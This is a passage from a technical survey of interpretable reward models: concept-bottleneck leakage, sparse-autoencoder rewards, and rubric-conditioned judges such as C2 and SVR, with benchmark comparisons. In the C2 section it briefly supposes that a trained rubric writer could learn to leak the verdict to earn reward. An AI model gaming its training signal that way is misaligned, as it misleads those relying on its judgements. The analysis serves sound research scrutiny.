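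Labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues focus on choosing which labels to buy. Each possible purchase is one concept on one pair. Their preferred rule picks the labels with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p_\theta(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p_\theta(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the unknown concept label, $p_\theta(s)$ is the prediction from one plausible version of the model, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ averages over versions. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that order would make the gain zero or negative.

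Suppose one version of the model gives answer A a 90% chance of being the more helpful and another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of one bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The expected gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, because the label will be evidence of which version is right. If both versions gave A a 50% chance, the model would be just as uncertain about the label, but the gain would be zero because the label wouldn't favour one version over the other.

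This rule improved concept accuracy faster than requesting labels at random or for the concepts with the most variable scores. Preference accuracy was about the same under every rule. The abstract's claim that the method speeds up concept learning "without compromising preference accuracy" is based on that comparison, in which every model has the same bottleneck. Laguna and colleagues show the accuracies only as curves and include no unrestricted reward model of the same size, so the recovered share can't be calculated.

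Even with such a model, the experiment would provide little evidence about human approval. According to an appendix, the preference labels favour whichever answer has the higher weighted sum of GPT-4o's ten concept scores. CB-RM also computes a weighted sum of ten concepts, so a bottleneck should lose almost nothing on these labels. Real annotators may care about something that isn't on the list, and then either the bottleneck loses accuracy or the information gets through some other way.

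### How a politeness score can carry length

Suppose a reward model scores politeness from 0 to 1, and nearly every answer in the dataset is polite. Answer A scores 0.71 and answer B scores 0.74. A person would call both polite. If any score above 0.5 counts as polite, the model's scores agree with that judgment, and its concept accuracy on this pair is perfect.

Now suppose the politeness score also rises by 0.01 for every 100 words, and B is 300 words longer. If the second stage gives politeness a weight of 40, the resulting gap of 0.03 becomes a lead of 1.2 points, or a 77% chance that B wins. If people in this dataset like longer answers, that prediction will often be right, but the model's explanation, that B is more polite, will be false. Small differences in the score could also encode the answer's topic or a blend of several properties.

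CB-RM learns which answer is better on each concept, so it has to give that answer the higher score for the concept. The size of the difference between the scores can still carry other information.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced this kind of leakage deliberately. They generated data from three independent numbers, with a positive label whenever at least two of the three were above zero. Their bottleneck had only two concepts, the signs of the first two numbers. When those signs differ, the label depends entirely on the third number, so a predictor given only the two true signs can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores contained information about the third number and predicted its sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

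Sequential training doesn't fully solve the problem. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues predicted whether handwritten digits were odd or even from only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. They trained the concept scorer first, without the odd or even labels. A predictor using its scores was still right 69% of the time, against the expected 50%. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for that concept, so digits with different shapes get different scores even when none of them is a 4.

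*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage in terms of mutual information. A concept score leaks if it contains more information about the label than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_k;Y) > I(C_k;Y)$$

where $\hat{C}_k$ is the network's score and $C_k$ the true value. In the digit experiment, the right-hand side is zero. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck works as labelled, and accuracy above what the true concepts allow is evidence that it doesn't.

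### Testing for leakage

The easiest way to test whether predictions depend on small differences between scores is to round every score to yes or no. In the politeness example, both answers become a yes, so the lead disappears and the prediction drops from 77% to 50%. If accuracy across a whole test set barely changes after rounding, it can't depend much on those small differences.

A large drop is harder to interpret, because rounding also discards real differences in degree, such as how polite two polite answers are. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* likewise allows that part of the gap it studies may reflect real visual evidence that yes-or-no annotations miss. Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because ten yes-or-no concepts still allow 1,024 combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless random concepts scored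 this way carried a surprising amount of information about the data.

Another test replaces the network's scores with human judgements of the same concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor using the true concepts. The second stage should be refitted to the human judgements first, because weights tuned to gaps of 0.03 may give odd results on ones and zeros.

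*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a sharper version of this comparison. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the weakest concepts, it trains one classifier on the true values and another on the network's scores. The true values of these weak concepts should predict the label poorly, so if the network's scores predict it well, they probably contain information other than the concepts.

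Developers can also intervene on one concept by correcting its score, leaving the others alone and checking how the prediction changes. If the model uses the concept as intended, replacing wrong scores with right ones should usually improve the prediction. In a leaky model it can reduce accuracy, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* points out, because the correction overwrites the information hidden in the score. Interventions can also reveal differences between models like those compared in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), which have similar accuracy on both concepts and task but different amounts of leakage.

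Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks can leak, but they don't report any of these tests for CB-RM. Leakage could not have helped the model much in their experiment, since the ten concepts determined the preference. The risk of leakage is greater with human choices, because no list of ten concepts is complete, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that a missing concept made leakage worse.

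A developer can produce the scores without using preference labels, as Go and colleagues did. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, do this on a larger scale, with 89 criteria drawn from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A language model scores each answer on each criterion, and a linear model predicts rankings from the scores. The same language model supplied the rankings, so the study doesn't test how well the method predicts human choices. On prompts about helpfulness and harm, two of the three versions agreed with established neural reward models about as often as those models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for the third version and on the other prompts.

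Gaebler and colleagues also trained reward models on preference labels that were deliberately gender-biased. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the one limited to written criteria reproduced much less of it. The limited model should predict the biased labels less accurately, but a developer who doesn't want the bias would welcome that.

### Features named after training

The Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model (SARM) also has a bottleneck, but its concepts aren't chosen in advance. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of a Llama 3 model halfway through its layers. They discard the later layers and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. After training, GPT-4o names the features by reading texts that activate them.

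The largest version, SARM-4B, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B, the best ordinary reward model of comparable origin in Zhang and colleagues' table, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. The bottleneck didn't appear to lower accuracy in this comparison, but the competing models' scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train an ordinary reward model on the same half of Llama with the same data. Their two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every competing model in the table. Without an ordinary model of that size, it's impossible to tell whether the bottleneck or the smaller network caused the lower scores.

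The paper's closest control replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size. This lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4, so the autoencoder's training evidently helped. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether the random layer stayed frozen, as the encoder did, and a frozen random layer would be a weak substitute for an ordinary reward model.

SARM's explanations are also less readable than the term "weighted sum" suggests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has internal states of 4,096 numbers, which the paper's settings expand to about 65,000 features. Up to 192 of these are active for any one answer, so a complete explanation of its reward would list each of them by name, with its weight.

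The feature names can also be imprecise. One feature with a positive weight is called "Ethical considerations". The texts that activate it include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email and the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may partly track a courteous closing line, in which case the model could reward courtesy while an auditor believed it was rewarding ethics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

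They did test an intervention, multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts, while other rewards hardly changed. This shows that the feature gives some control over the model, but not how much of the 73.6 depends on the features matching their names. The layers below the frozen encoder also kept training on the preference data, so the preference loss could still change what activated each feature.

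### Random directions predict almost as well

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the control that SARM lacks. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses a published sparse autoencoder to pick 256 directions in the model's internal states. Half belong to features that are active more often for preferred answers, and half to features that are active more often for rejected ones. For each answer, SparseRM measures how far the internal state points in each direction, and a small neural network turns the 256 measurements into a reward.

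The table shows the accuracy of that reward network with four different inputs, all from Gemma-2-9B. DenseRM, the opaque control, receives the whole internal state.

| Input to the reward network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole internal state (DenseRM) | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
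| Activations of the autoencoder's features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

SparseRM's recovered share is at least 99% on all three datasets, but random directions, which have no meaning, recover between 93% and 96%. A few hundred random measurements of a network's internal state apparently preserve most of the information the reward network needs. Choosing meaningful directions added only 1.4 to 2.9 points.

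The last row further weakens the case for the names. A feature's name describes the texts that activate it, but SparseRM uses the direction measurements, which generally aren't zero even when the feature is inactive. When Liu and colleagues used the activations themselves, accuracy was about the same as with random directions. For TruthfulQA, they say that four of the top ten features relate directly to judging whether a statement is correct. One of those four is named "WRONG, untrue remarks", but another is named "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". The reward network also has a hidden layer, so no single weight shows how much any feature affected the score.

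Liu and colleagues also compared SparseRM with ordinary reward models they fine-tuned on the same small datasets. With Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM was the most accurate on TruthfulQA and beat most of the others on the two safety datasets, though the paper gives these results only as charts. This is good evidence that a small reward network can do well when labels are scarce. But the tasks were easy, with accuracies above 90%, and the TruthfulQA pairs test whether an answer is true rather than whether people approve of it.

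When Liu and colleagues used SparseRM to filter training data for a chatbot, the resulting chatbots scored slightly higher than those trained with DenseRM, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. They attribute this to the selected directions changing less between the original pairs and the chatbot's own answers. Limiting a reward model's input may therefore help it generalise, even if the concept names explain little.

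### Nineteen labelled scores

A network can also represent a concept accurately without that concept predicting what people choose. A single informal study, a forum post without peer review, examined this in ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each answer 19 labelled scores and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. One forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing, which is another reason to be cautious about its figures.

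The study first trained simple classifiers to predict, from ArmoRM's internal state, whether an answer scored above or below the median on each property. They were right between 74% and 92% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the scores measure the properties they are named after, because ArmoRM computes each score as a weighted sum of that same internal state. A classifier could therefore recover the "safety" score whether or not that score measures safety.

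On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, most of the scores predicted human choices poorly. Readability scores matched the human choice in 71.1% of pairs, safety scores in 52.0% and helpfulness scores in 42.9%. According to the study's summary, only readability beat chance, but the study used a threshold of 65% rather than 50%. Depth (61.3%) and truthfulness (59.9%) were also well above chance for a sample of that size.

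The verbosity score predicted the preferred answer in only 39.0% of these pairs. The study then built pairs from HelpSteer2 in which human ratings differed clearly on verbosity and only slightly on four other properties. On those pairs, the verbosity score picked the more verbose answer 95.0% of the time. So a score can predict preferences poorly even if its label is correct. ArmoRM can apparently recognise verbosity very well, but the HH-RLHF annotators didn't choose answers for being verbose.

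A high score doesn't mean the label is right, either. Readability was the best predictor on HH-RLHF, but on HelpSteer2 pairs chosen for overall quality it was right only 46.9% of the time. Many of the 19 scores also rise and fall together. Helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94, and safety and honesty had one of 0.86. An auditor who attributes a reward to honesty may be looking at much the same signal that ArmoRM reports as safety.

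## Giving rubrics to a predictor that is already strong

The earlier comparisons mostly tested whether a readable predictor could replace an opaque one. Testing whether written reasons improve an already strong predictor requires a different experiment, in which a predictor that already has the prompt and both answers is also given a written rationale. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from a rubric based on the same text, so any gain must come from the limits of a real predictor or from information that the rubric's writer had and the predictor lacked.

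### Reward models that write before they judge

Most of the predictors in these experiments already write their own reasons. A reasoning reward model writes an analysis before giving its verdict, whereas a scalar reward model outputs only a score. The design goes back to the critique-out-loud reward models that Zachary Ankner and colleagues introduced in 2024, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. Later models such as J1, Think-RM and RM-R1 are trained with reinforcement learning to predict preferences by reasoning.

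In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several analyses of the same preference pair. Suppose it writes eight and six end in the right verdict. If the reward is +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. A right verdict's reward is then 0.58 standard deviations above the average, and a wrong one's is 1.73 below it. Training makes the text of analyses with the right verdict more likely and the text of the others less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

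The reward depends on the verdict and the output format, so this training doesn't check whether the analysis gives the real reason for the verdict. Writing the analysis does let the model do more computation, typically 800 to 1,000 tokens per pair in the experiments below.

### How C2 tells a helpful rubric from a misleading one

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested whether such a model improves when it also gets a rubric. They used two language models with 8 billion parameters, Tulu3-8B-SFT and the stronger Qwen3-8B, and trained them on 5,000 AI-labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. Each rubric has a short analysis of the task followed by a checklist of questions about the answers. The model that writes the rubric sees the prompt and both answers but not the label.

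To find out which rubrics help, Kawabata and Sugawara measured how each one changed the base model's judgement. They define the margin under rubric $r$ as

$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid c, r) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c, r)$$

where $c$ is the prompt with both answers, $l$ is the correct label and $\bar{l}$ the opposite one. The margin is positive when the model favours the correct answer. With $m_\emptyset$ as the margin when there is no rubric, a rubric counts as helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and as misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$.

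Suppose the model gives the correct answer a 60% chance without a rubric, a margin of 0.4. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 31% is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the model still picks the correct answer.

For each of the 5,000 pairs, the model wrote 16 rubrics. If these didn't include both a helpful rubric, which led the model to the right answer, and a misleading one, which led it to the wrong answer, it tried again up to five times. Tulu3 produced both kinds for 4,903 pairs and Qwen3 for 4,648. Since each model could write rubrics leading to either answer on more than nine pairs in ten, it's hard to put much trust in a single plausible rubric.

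Kawabata and Sugawara kept the strongest helpful rubric and the strongest misleading one, and trained the rubric writer to prefer the helpful one. They used the same rubrics to train the judge with GRPO to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving its verdict, with separate rewards for a correct label and a correct verdict. When the trained judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and has the judge decide again without one.

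### Rubrics from the same model and from a larger one

The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks: RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning; its successor, RewardBench 2; RM-Bench, where the worse answer may be more polished; and JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can spot the factually or logically correct answer. The margins are standard deviations over three training runs and don't include the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions.

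| Condition | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model as judge | 45.3% ± 0.5 | 75.0% ± 0.3 |
| Reasoning reward model | 55.0% ± 0.4 | 74.7% ± 0.4 |
| Same, with self-written rubrics | 52.8% ± 0.5 | 75.6% ± 0.3 |
| Same, with rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4% ± 0.4 | 78.4% ± 0.5 |
| C2 | 58.3% ± 0.4 | 78.5% ± 0.4 |

Random guessing would score well below 50% on these benchmarks, because RewardBench 2 offers four answers and JudgeBench counts a verdict only if it is correct with the answers in both orders.

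Self-written rubrics lowered Tulu3's accuracy by 2.2 points and raised Qwen3's by 0.9. Rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, raised Tulu3's accuracy by 15.4 points and Qwen3's by 3.7. The judge and its training were the same in all three conditions, so these differences come from adding the rubrics. However, the larger model uses additional computation, which Kawabata and Sugawara don't match across conditions.

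Self-written rubrics probably helped little because the judge's prompt, even without a rubric, already tells it to write down criteria for a good response before comparing the answers. A self-written rubric adds a second list of criteria from a model with the same knowledge, and if that list is poor, the judge may follow it anyway.

The larger model can give the judge something it lacks, which may be the solution to the problem more than a standard for judging it. In one example, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two numbers given their greatest common divisor and least common multiple. One answer overlooks a pair of factors and gets 120, while the other gets the correct 72. With Qwen3-32B's rubric, the judge checks whether the answer lists every pair of factors without a common divisor. That is the step the wrong answer missed, so the judge has much less mathematics left to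 do.

Tulu3's gains fit this explanation. Its accuracy rose most on JudgeBench, the benchmark where knowing the solution matters most, from 35.8% to 59.2%. Even with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, Tulu3 had a lower average accuracy than Qwen3-8B did with no rubric and no training. The rubrics seem to have passed on some of Qwen3-32B's knowledge, which increased the usable information Tulu3 had.

But Qwen3-32B may also have passed its verdict to the judge. It read both answers before writing each rubric, and could state in its analysis which was better. One generated rubric in the paper includes the statement "Assistant B excels in Completeness and Helpfulness" before any criteria. The judge can then copy a stronger model's choice without using its criteria. This is similar to label leakage, although Qwen3-32B never saw the correct label at test time. Kawabata and Sugawara don't report how accurate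 Qwen3-32B would be as a judge alone. If it scored well above 78.4%, the rubrics would be an inefficient way of using it.

### What a misleading rubric costs

In a separate experiment on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, Kawabata and Sugawara sorted self-written rubrics by quality. GPT-5 scored each rubric from 1 to 5, and they kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2).

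| Rubric given to the reasoning model | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High-quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low-quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

With 300 pairs, the standard errors are nearly three points, so random rubrics made no clear difference, but the effects of good and bad rubrics are too large to be noise. The judges evidently read and followed the rubrics, which often led them to the wrong answer.

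However, the gain from good rubrics is partly circular. GPT-5 saw both answers when it scored the rubrics, and its instructions reserve the lowest score for rubrics that would lead to incorrect judgements, including those biased towards the worse answer. High-scoring rubrics therefore tend to favour the answer GPT-5 prefers, so some of the added accuracy may come from GPT-5's own judgement. The experiment shows that a rubric's content matters, but an 8-billion-parameter model couldn't have made the same selection on its own.

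C2's trained judge made it much less sensitive to bad rubrics. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary reasoning model based on Qwen3 fell from 73% to 52%, while C2 fell from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3, the ordinary model fell from 53% to 39% and C2 from 51% to 46%. C2 did slightly worse with Tulu3 when most rubrics were good, apparently because the weaker judge also rejected some helpful ones.

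### How much of C2's gain comes from the text

C2 beat the reasoning model without rubrics by 3.3 points with Tulu3 and 3.8 with Qwen3. Both systems start from the same base model and the same 5,000 labelled pairs. Kawabata and Sugawara also roughly matched the amount of training each judge received, running three passes over the data for the model without rubrics and one for C2, whose dataset is three times as large. This match excludes the computation C2 needs to write and test at least 80,000 rubrics beforehand and to train the rubric writer.

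C2 generates about 2.3 times as many tokens per pair as the ordinary model, so they also compared the two at similar inference compute. They had the ordinary model judge each RewardBench pair 2.5 times as often and took a majority vote. C2 still led by about two points with Qwen3 and two to three with Tulu3, so extra compute alone doesn't account for the gain, at least on that benchmark.

The lead still reflects both better rubrics and a better-trained judge. An ablation helps separate the two effects by giving the trained writer's rubrics to the ordinary reasoning model. The table averages three benchmarks and leaves out JudgeBench, which the ablation didn't cover.

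| System | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, no rubric | 61.4% | 79.6% |
| Reasoning model, untrained writer's rubrics | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| Reasoning model, trained writer's rubrics | 62.7% | 81.2% |
| C2 | 64.5% | 83.5% |

The trained writer's rubrics raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 1.3 points with Tulu3 and 1.6 with Qwen3. This comparison comes close to measuring the increment defined in the opening section, since only the rationale changes. The rest of C2's lead appears only with the trained judge, and Kawabata and Sugawara don't report that judge's accuracy without rubrics. The judge may have improved simply because it was trained on three versions of each labelled pair, with a good rubric, a bad one and none.

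The trained writer could also have learned to name the better answer in its rubrics. That is an easy way to earn reward, because training favours whichever rubric moves the judge furthest towards the correct label. Some evidence suggests that the quality of the rubrics improved too. In a blind check of 80 rubrics from each writer, the share with no errors rose from 35% to 52.5%, and the share that were too vague fell from 34% to 5%. However, the check had no error category for giving away the verdict.

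### Learning weights from close calls

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by choosing the rubrics before the judge sees either answer. The system, SVR, keeps a bank of about 1,000 one-sentence rubrics and picks six for each prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, writes the bank from labelled pairs by naming what the preferred answer does better. The pairs come from HelpSteer3, a human-annotated dataset, and about 36,600 remained after Sun and colleagues removed overlaps with their benchmarks.

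The judge compares the two answers on each rubric and produces a number $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25. If only answer A satisfies the rubric, that contributes +1, and being the better answer on that rubric contributes another 0.25. The system then adds up the results:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the rubric's general weight and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to the prompt, which a small network estimates from the words in the prompt. A positive $F$ means answer A wins.

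In an invented example, three rubrics have combined weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the judge's comparison scores are +1.25, −0.25 and −1.25. The weighted sum $F$ is 0.55, so A wins. With equal weights, the scores would sum to −0.25 and B would win.

Sun and colleagues call their training objective max-margin, after the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The loss they minimise for each pair is

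$$\log\big(1 + e^{-F}\big)$$

with $F$ calculated so that a positive value favours the preferred answer. This is the logistic loss that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models use. A true max-margin loss drops to zero once a pair is far enough on the right side, whereas this one keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. SVR differs from a scalar reward model mainly in what it adds up. A second term in the loss discourages the system from choosing near-duplicate rubrics together.

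The method resembles a support vector machine more closely in how it chooses examples. After each round of fitting, Sun and colleagues collect the pairs with $F$ at or below 0.2, which the system gets wrong or barely gets right. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B writes a new answer meant to look plausible but be worse than the preferred one in some important way. The system adds this answer to the existing rejected ones and keeps whichever is most likely to beat the preferred answer. These hard negatives go into the next round of training, and the model writes new rubrics to tell them apart from the preferred answers.

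No person checks that a hard negative is really worse. The procedure also favours answers that the system rates highly, so it may pick the cases where GPT-OSS-120B failed to write a worse answer. In an ablation, leaving out the written negatives lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, so they seem to help on balance.

### A large gain on one benchmark and almost none on three others

Sun and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and compared SVR with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, and RM-R1, a reasoning reward model with 7 billion. Their fourth benchmark, RubricBench, has 1,147 pairs selected because their superficial features tend to mislead judges. Each pair has a human-written rubric. The figures for the other three benchmarks are averages over each benchmark's categories.

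| Predictor | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 96.3% | 84.3% | 92.5% | 61.0% |
| RM-R1 | 83.0% | 58.4% | 70.3% | 46.0% |
| Default judge | 93.7% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Judge with self-written rubrics | 82.2% | 78.7% | 73.3% | 59.0% |
| SVR | 91.0% | 81.5% | 91.6% | 82.8% |

Skywork, the scalar model, beat SVR on all three general benchmarks. Across their 12 categories, Skywork averaged 90.3%, SVR 87.2% and the default judge 87.0%. Skywork and SVR differ in base model, training data and inference compute. SVR's judge is about 15 times larger, but Skywork was trained on far more preference pairs. SVR and the default judge use the same model. Adding a bank of rubrics learned from tens of thousands of labelled pairs raised that model's average by 0.2 points, even though SVR also spends extra computation on judging each rubric.

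That average combines large changes in both directions. SVR raised accuracy on precise instruction-following in RewardBench 2 from 67.5% to 81.9% but lowered it on safety from 83.3% to 72.4%. Only 33 rubrics in the bank concern safety, and Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to a shortage of refusals in the training data. So rubrics can help a strong judge on one kind of prompt but replace its own better judgement on another.

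Self-written rubrics did badly again, lowering the judge's average on the general benchmarks by 8.5 points. Sun and colleagues tried them with five judge models on RubricBench. The rubrics helped two models and hurt three, with almost no change on average.

On RubricBench itself, SVR scored 82.8%, close to the 83.1% that the same judge reached with human-written rubrics. This was 27.6 points above the default judge, though the benchmark was designed to defeat that judge's usual tendencies. Four other judge models scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the bank, so the gain doesn't depend on using one particular judge.

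The rubrics' wording seems to explain less of this gain than one might expect. When Sun and colleagues kept the six chosen rubrics but counted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%, only about five points above the result with rubrics the judge wrote itself. Using only the top-ranked rubric, a single sentence chosen from the prompt alone, gave 81.5% accuracy and so preserved nearly all of the gain.

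The rubrics SVR selected often weren't about the subject of the prompt. In Sun and colleagues' count of its selections on RubricBench, science and mathematics rubrics account for 2 of 45,693 and code rubrics for 32, yet SVR was right on 82.4% of the science and mathematics pairs and 83.4% of the code pairs. Safety rubrics account for 32% of selections, although the reported percentages suggest that only about 80 pairs concern safety. The total is about 40 selections per pair, not six, so the count may include rubrics that didn't affect the final decision. But if the count is roughly right, SVR judged most code pairs without using a code rubric.

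### Other contests with scalar models

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, report a larger advantage over scalar models. Their system, OpenRS, uses an unmodified language model to write criteria for each pair of answers under a general guideline, then compare the answers on each criterion. With a 235-billion-parameter judge, OpenRS averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks, against 84.3% for the best scalar model, which has 8 billion parameters.

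In one of their comparisons, Jia and colleagues use the same base model, Qwen3-8B, on both sides. They use the Chinese portion of PPE, a collection of real users' votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Benchmark | Scalar model | OpenRS | Pairs OpenRS called the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2% | 75.1% | 26.9% |
| PPE | 76.4% | 73.5% | 28.3% |
| RM-Bench | 82.6% | 92.4% | 15.1% |
| JudgeBench | 73.4% | 89.5% | 7.4% |

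OpenRS beat the scalar model by five points on average across four benchmarks, but it lost on PPE, the only one that consists of ordinary users' votes. Its large gains were on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where correctness matters more.

The scoring makes even these gains uncertain. OpenRS judges each pair in both orders and records a tie if its two verdicts conflict. On three of the benchmarks, its accuracy and its share of ties add up to more than 100%, so ties can't all count as errors. Jia and colleagues don't explain in the paper whether ties earn partial credit or are excluded. If they are excluded, OpenRS isn't scored on the pairs it finds hardest, while the scalar model is scored on every pair.

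The scalar model learned from 26 million preference pairs, while Jia and colleagues used about 2,000 to tune the general guideline and a small additional set to adapt it to PPE. But OpenRS uses much more compute to judge each pair. Jia and colleagues don't report how Qwen3-8B performs as a default judge, so we can't tell how much the criteria added to what the model could already do.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tests judges with and without a rubric, although its preferences concern images instead of text. On HPDv3, a large set of human choices between generated images, the scalar model HPSv3 scored 76.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.6% without a rubric and 78.3% with one, while GPT-5 went from 72.4% to 76.1%. Rubrics raised accuracy for all three judges tested on all four benchmarks, by 1.7 to 6.3 points. These comparisons hold the judge fixed, but the rubrics also add information from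 a few labelled pairs. The comparisons with trained reward models hold nothing fixed. On a second set of generated images, Gemini led HPSv3 by 15 points without a rubric, and the rubric added 3.8 points.

### Testing whether the words matter

Rubrics can raise accuracy without conveying anything about what people prefer. A longer prompt may lead a judge to write a longer analysis, and a checklist may make it compare the answers more carefully, whatever the items on the list are. To control for this, an experiment could give the judge an equally long but irrelevant rubric, such as one written for a different prompt. Only the difference in accuracy between the real rubric and the irrelevant one would show how much the real rubric's content helps predict preferences.

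Henneking and Beger ran a version of this test with an irrelevant constitution, which scored only about four points below their extracted principles on the harmlessness data. But they used a single text for the whole dataset rather than a rubric for each prompt.

C2 has no such control, but its random self-written rubrics partly serve as one. They have the same format as the good rubrics and didn't clearly improve either judge, so adding a checklist wasn't enough by itself. The low-quality rubrics are a poor substitute for irrelevant ones, because GPT-5 picked them partly for being misleading. Jia and colleagues come closer to such a control by changing only the guideline in an otherwise identical prompt. Accuracy on PPE fell from 82.3% to 74.6% when they used their first draft instead of the refined version. The guideline's content clearly matters there, although the draft was still relevant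 to the task.

The control would be most useful for SVR, whose ablations don't include it. Sun and colleagues could give the judge each RubricBench pair with the top rubric chosen for a different prompt. If accuracy fell to around 55%, the correctly matched rubric would be providing specific information about what makes an answer to that prompt better. If accuracy stayed near 80%, any narrow question would help the judge, and the rubric would be a poor explanation of why people preferred one answer to the other.

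## Reasons written by the annotators themselves

Language models wrote the rubrics and most of the principles discussed so far, so they had to guess what the annotators liked. In some datasets, annotators also explain their choices. These explanations can contain facts about the annotator that neither answer reveals.

Bell and colleagues use a preference pair from HelpSteer2 to show how a guess can go wrong. A user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In the first answer, the assistant says it doesn't speak "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the second, which is longer, the assistant names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the second.

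In the note, the annotator objects to tone, calling the first answer "a little snarky" and the request for English dismissive. Without the note, a reader could plausibly guess that the annotator wanted more detail.

Both explanations fit this choice, but they would predict different choices if the shorter answer were the warmer one. Anyone can see that the first answer is rude, but the answers don't show that this annotator cared more about rudeness than about detail. Knowing this could help predict her next choice.

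Some notes are less informative. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, a user asks for in-depth explanations, and the annotator prefers the longer answer because it is more structured and detailed, a reason a language model would probably have guessed.

Notes may also reflect the annotator's instructions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes guidelines that put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two answers were otherwise tied, annotators were to prefer the shorter one. Its notes average 483 characters. Those in the later HelpSteer3 dataset average 215, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) attributes the difference to a limit of one or two sentences.

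### Grounded Constitutional AI

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), turns such notes into a constitution. It modifies the ICAI algorithm in four steps.

1. A language model rewrites each note as one or more general principles, so it no longer has to guess the reason from the label.
2. A clustering method groups principles whose embeddings are sufficiently similar. ICAI fixes the number of groups in advance, which can force unrelated principles together.
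3. A language model summarises the five principles closest to the centre of each group, whereas ICAI picks one principle at random.
4. As in ICAI, the algorithm tests the resulting principles on the original preference pairs and keeps the best predictors.

The score in the last step is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant pairs} + 9}$$

The added 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on 9 of 10 relevant pairs scores 47%, while one that is right on 130 of 200 scores 62%.

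These principles make up half of the final constitution. The other half comes from PRISM, whose participants described in their own words how AI should behave before starting the study's conversations. Bell and colleagues added these general values because people rarely mention some concerns when they compare ordinary answers. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 notes.

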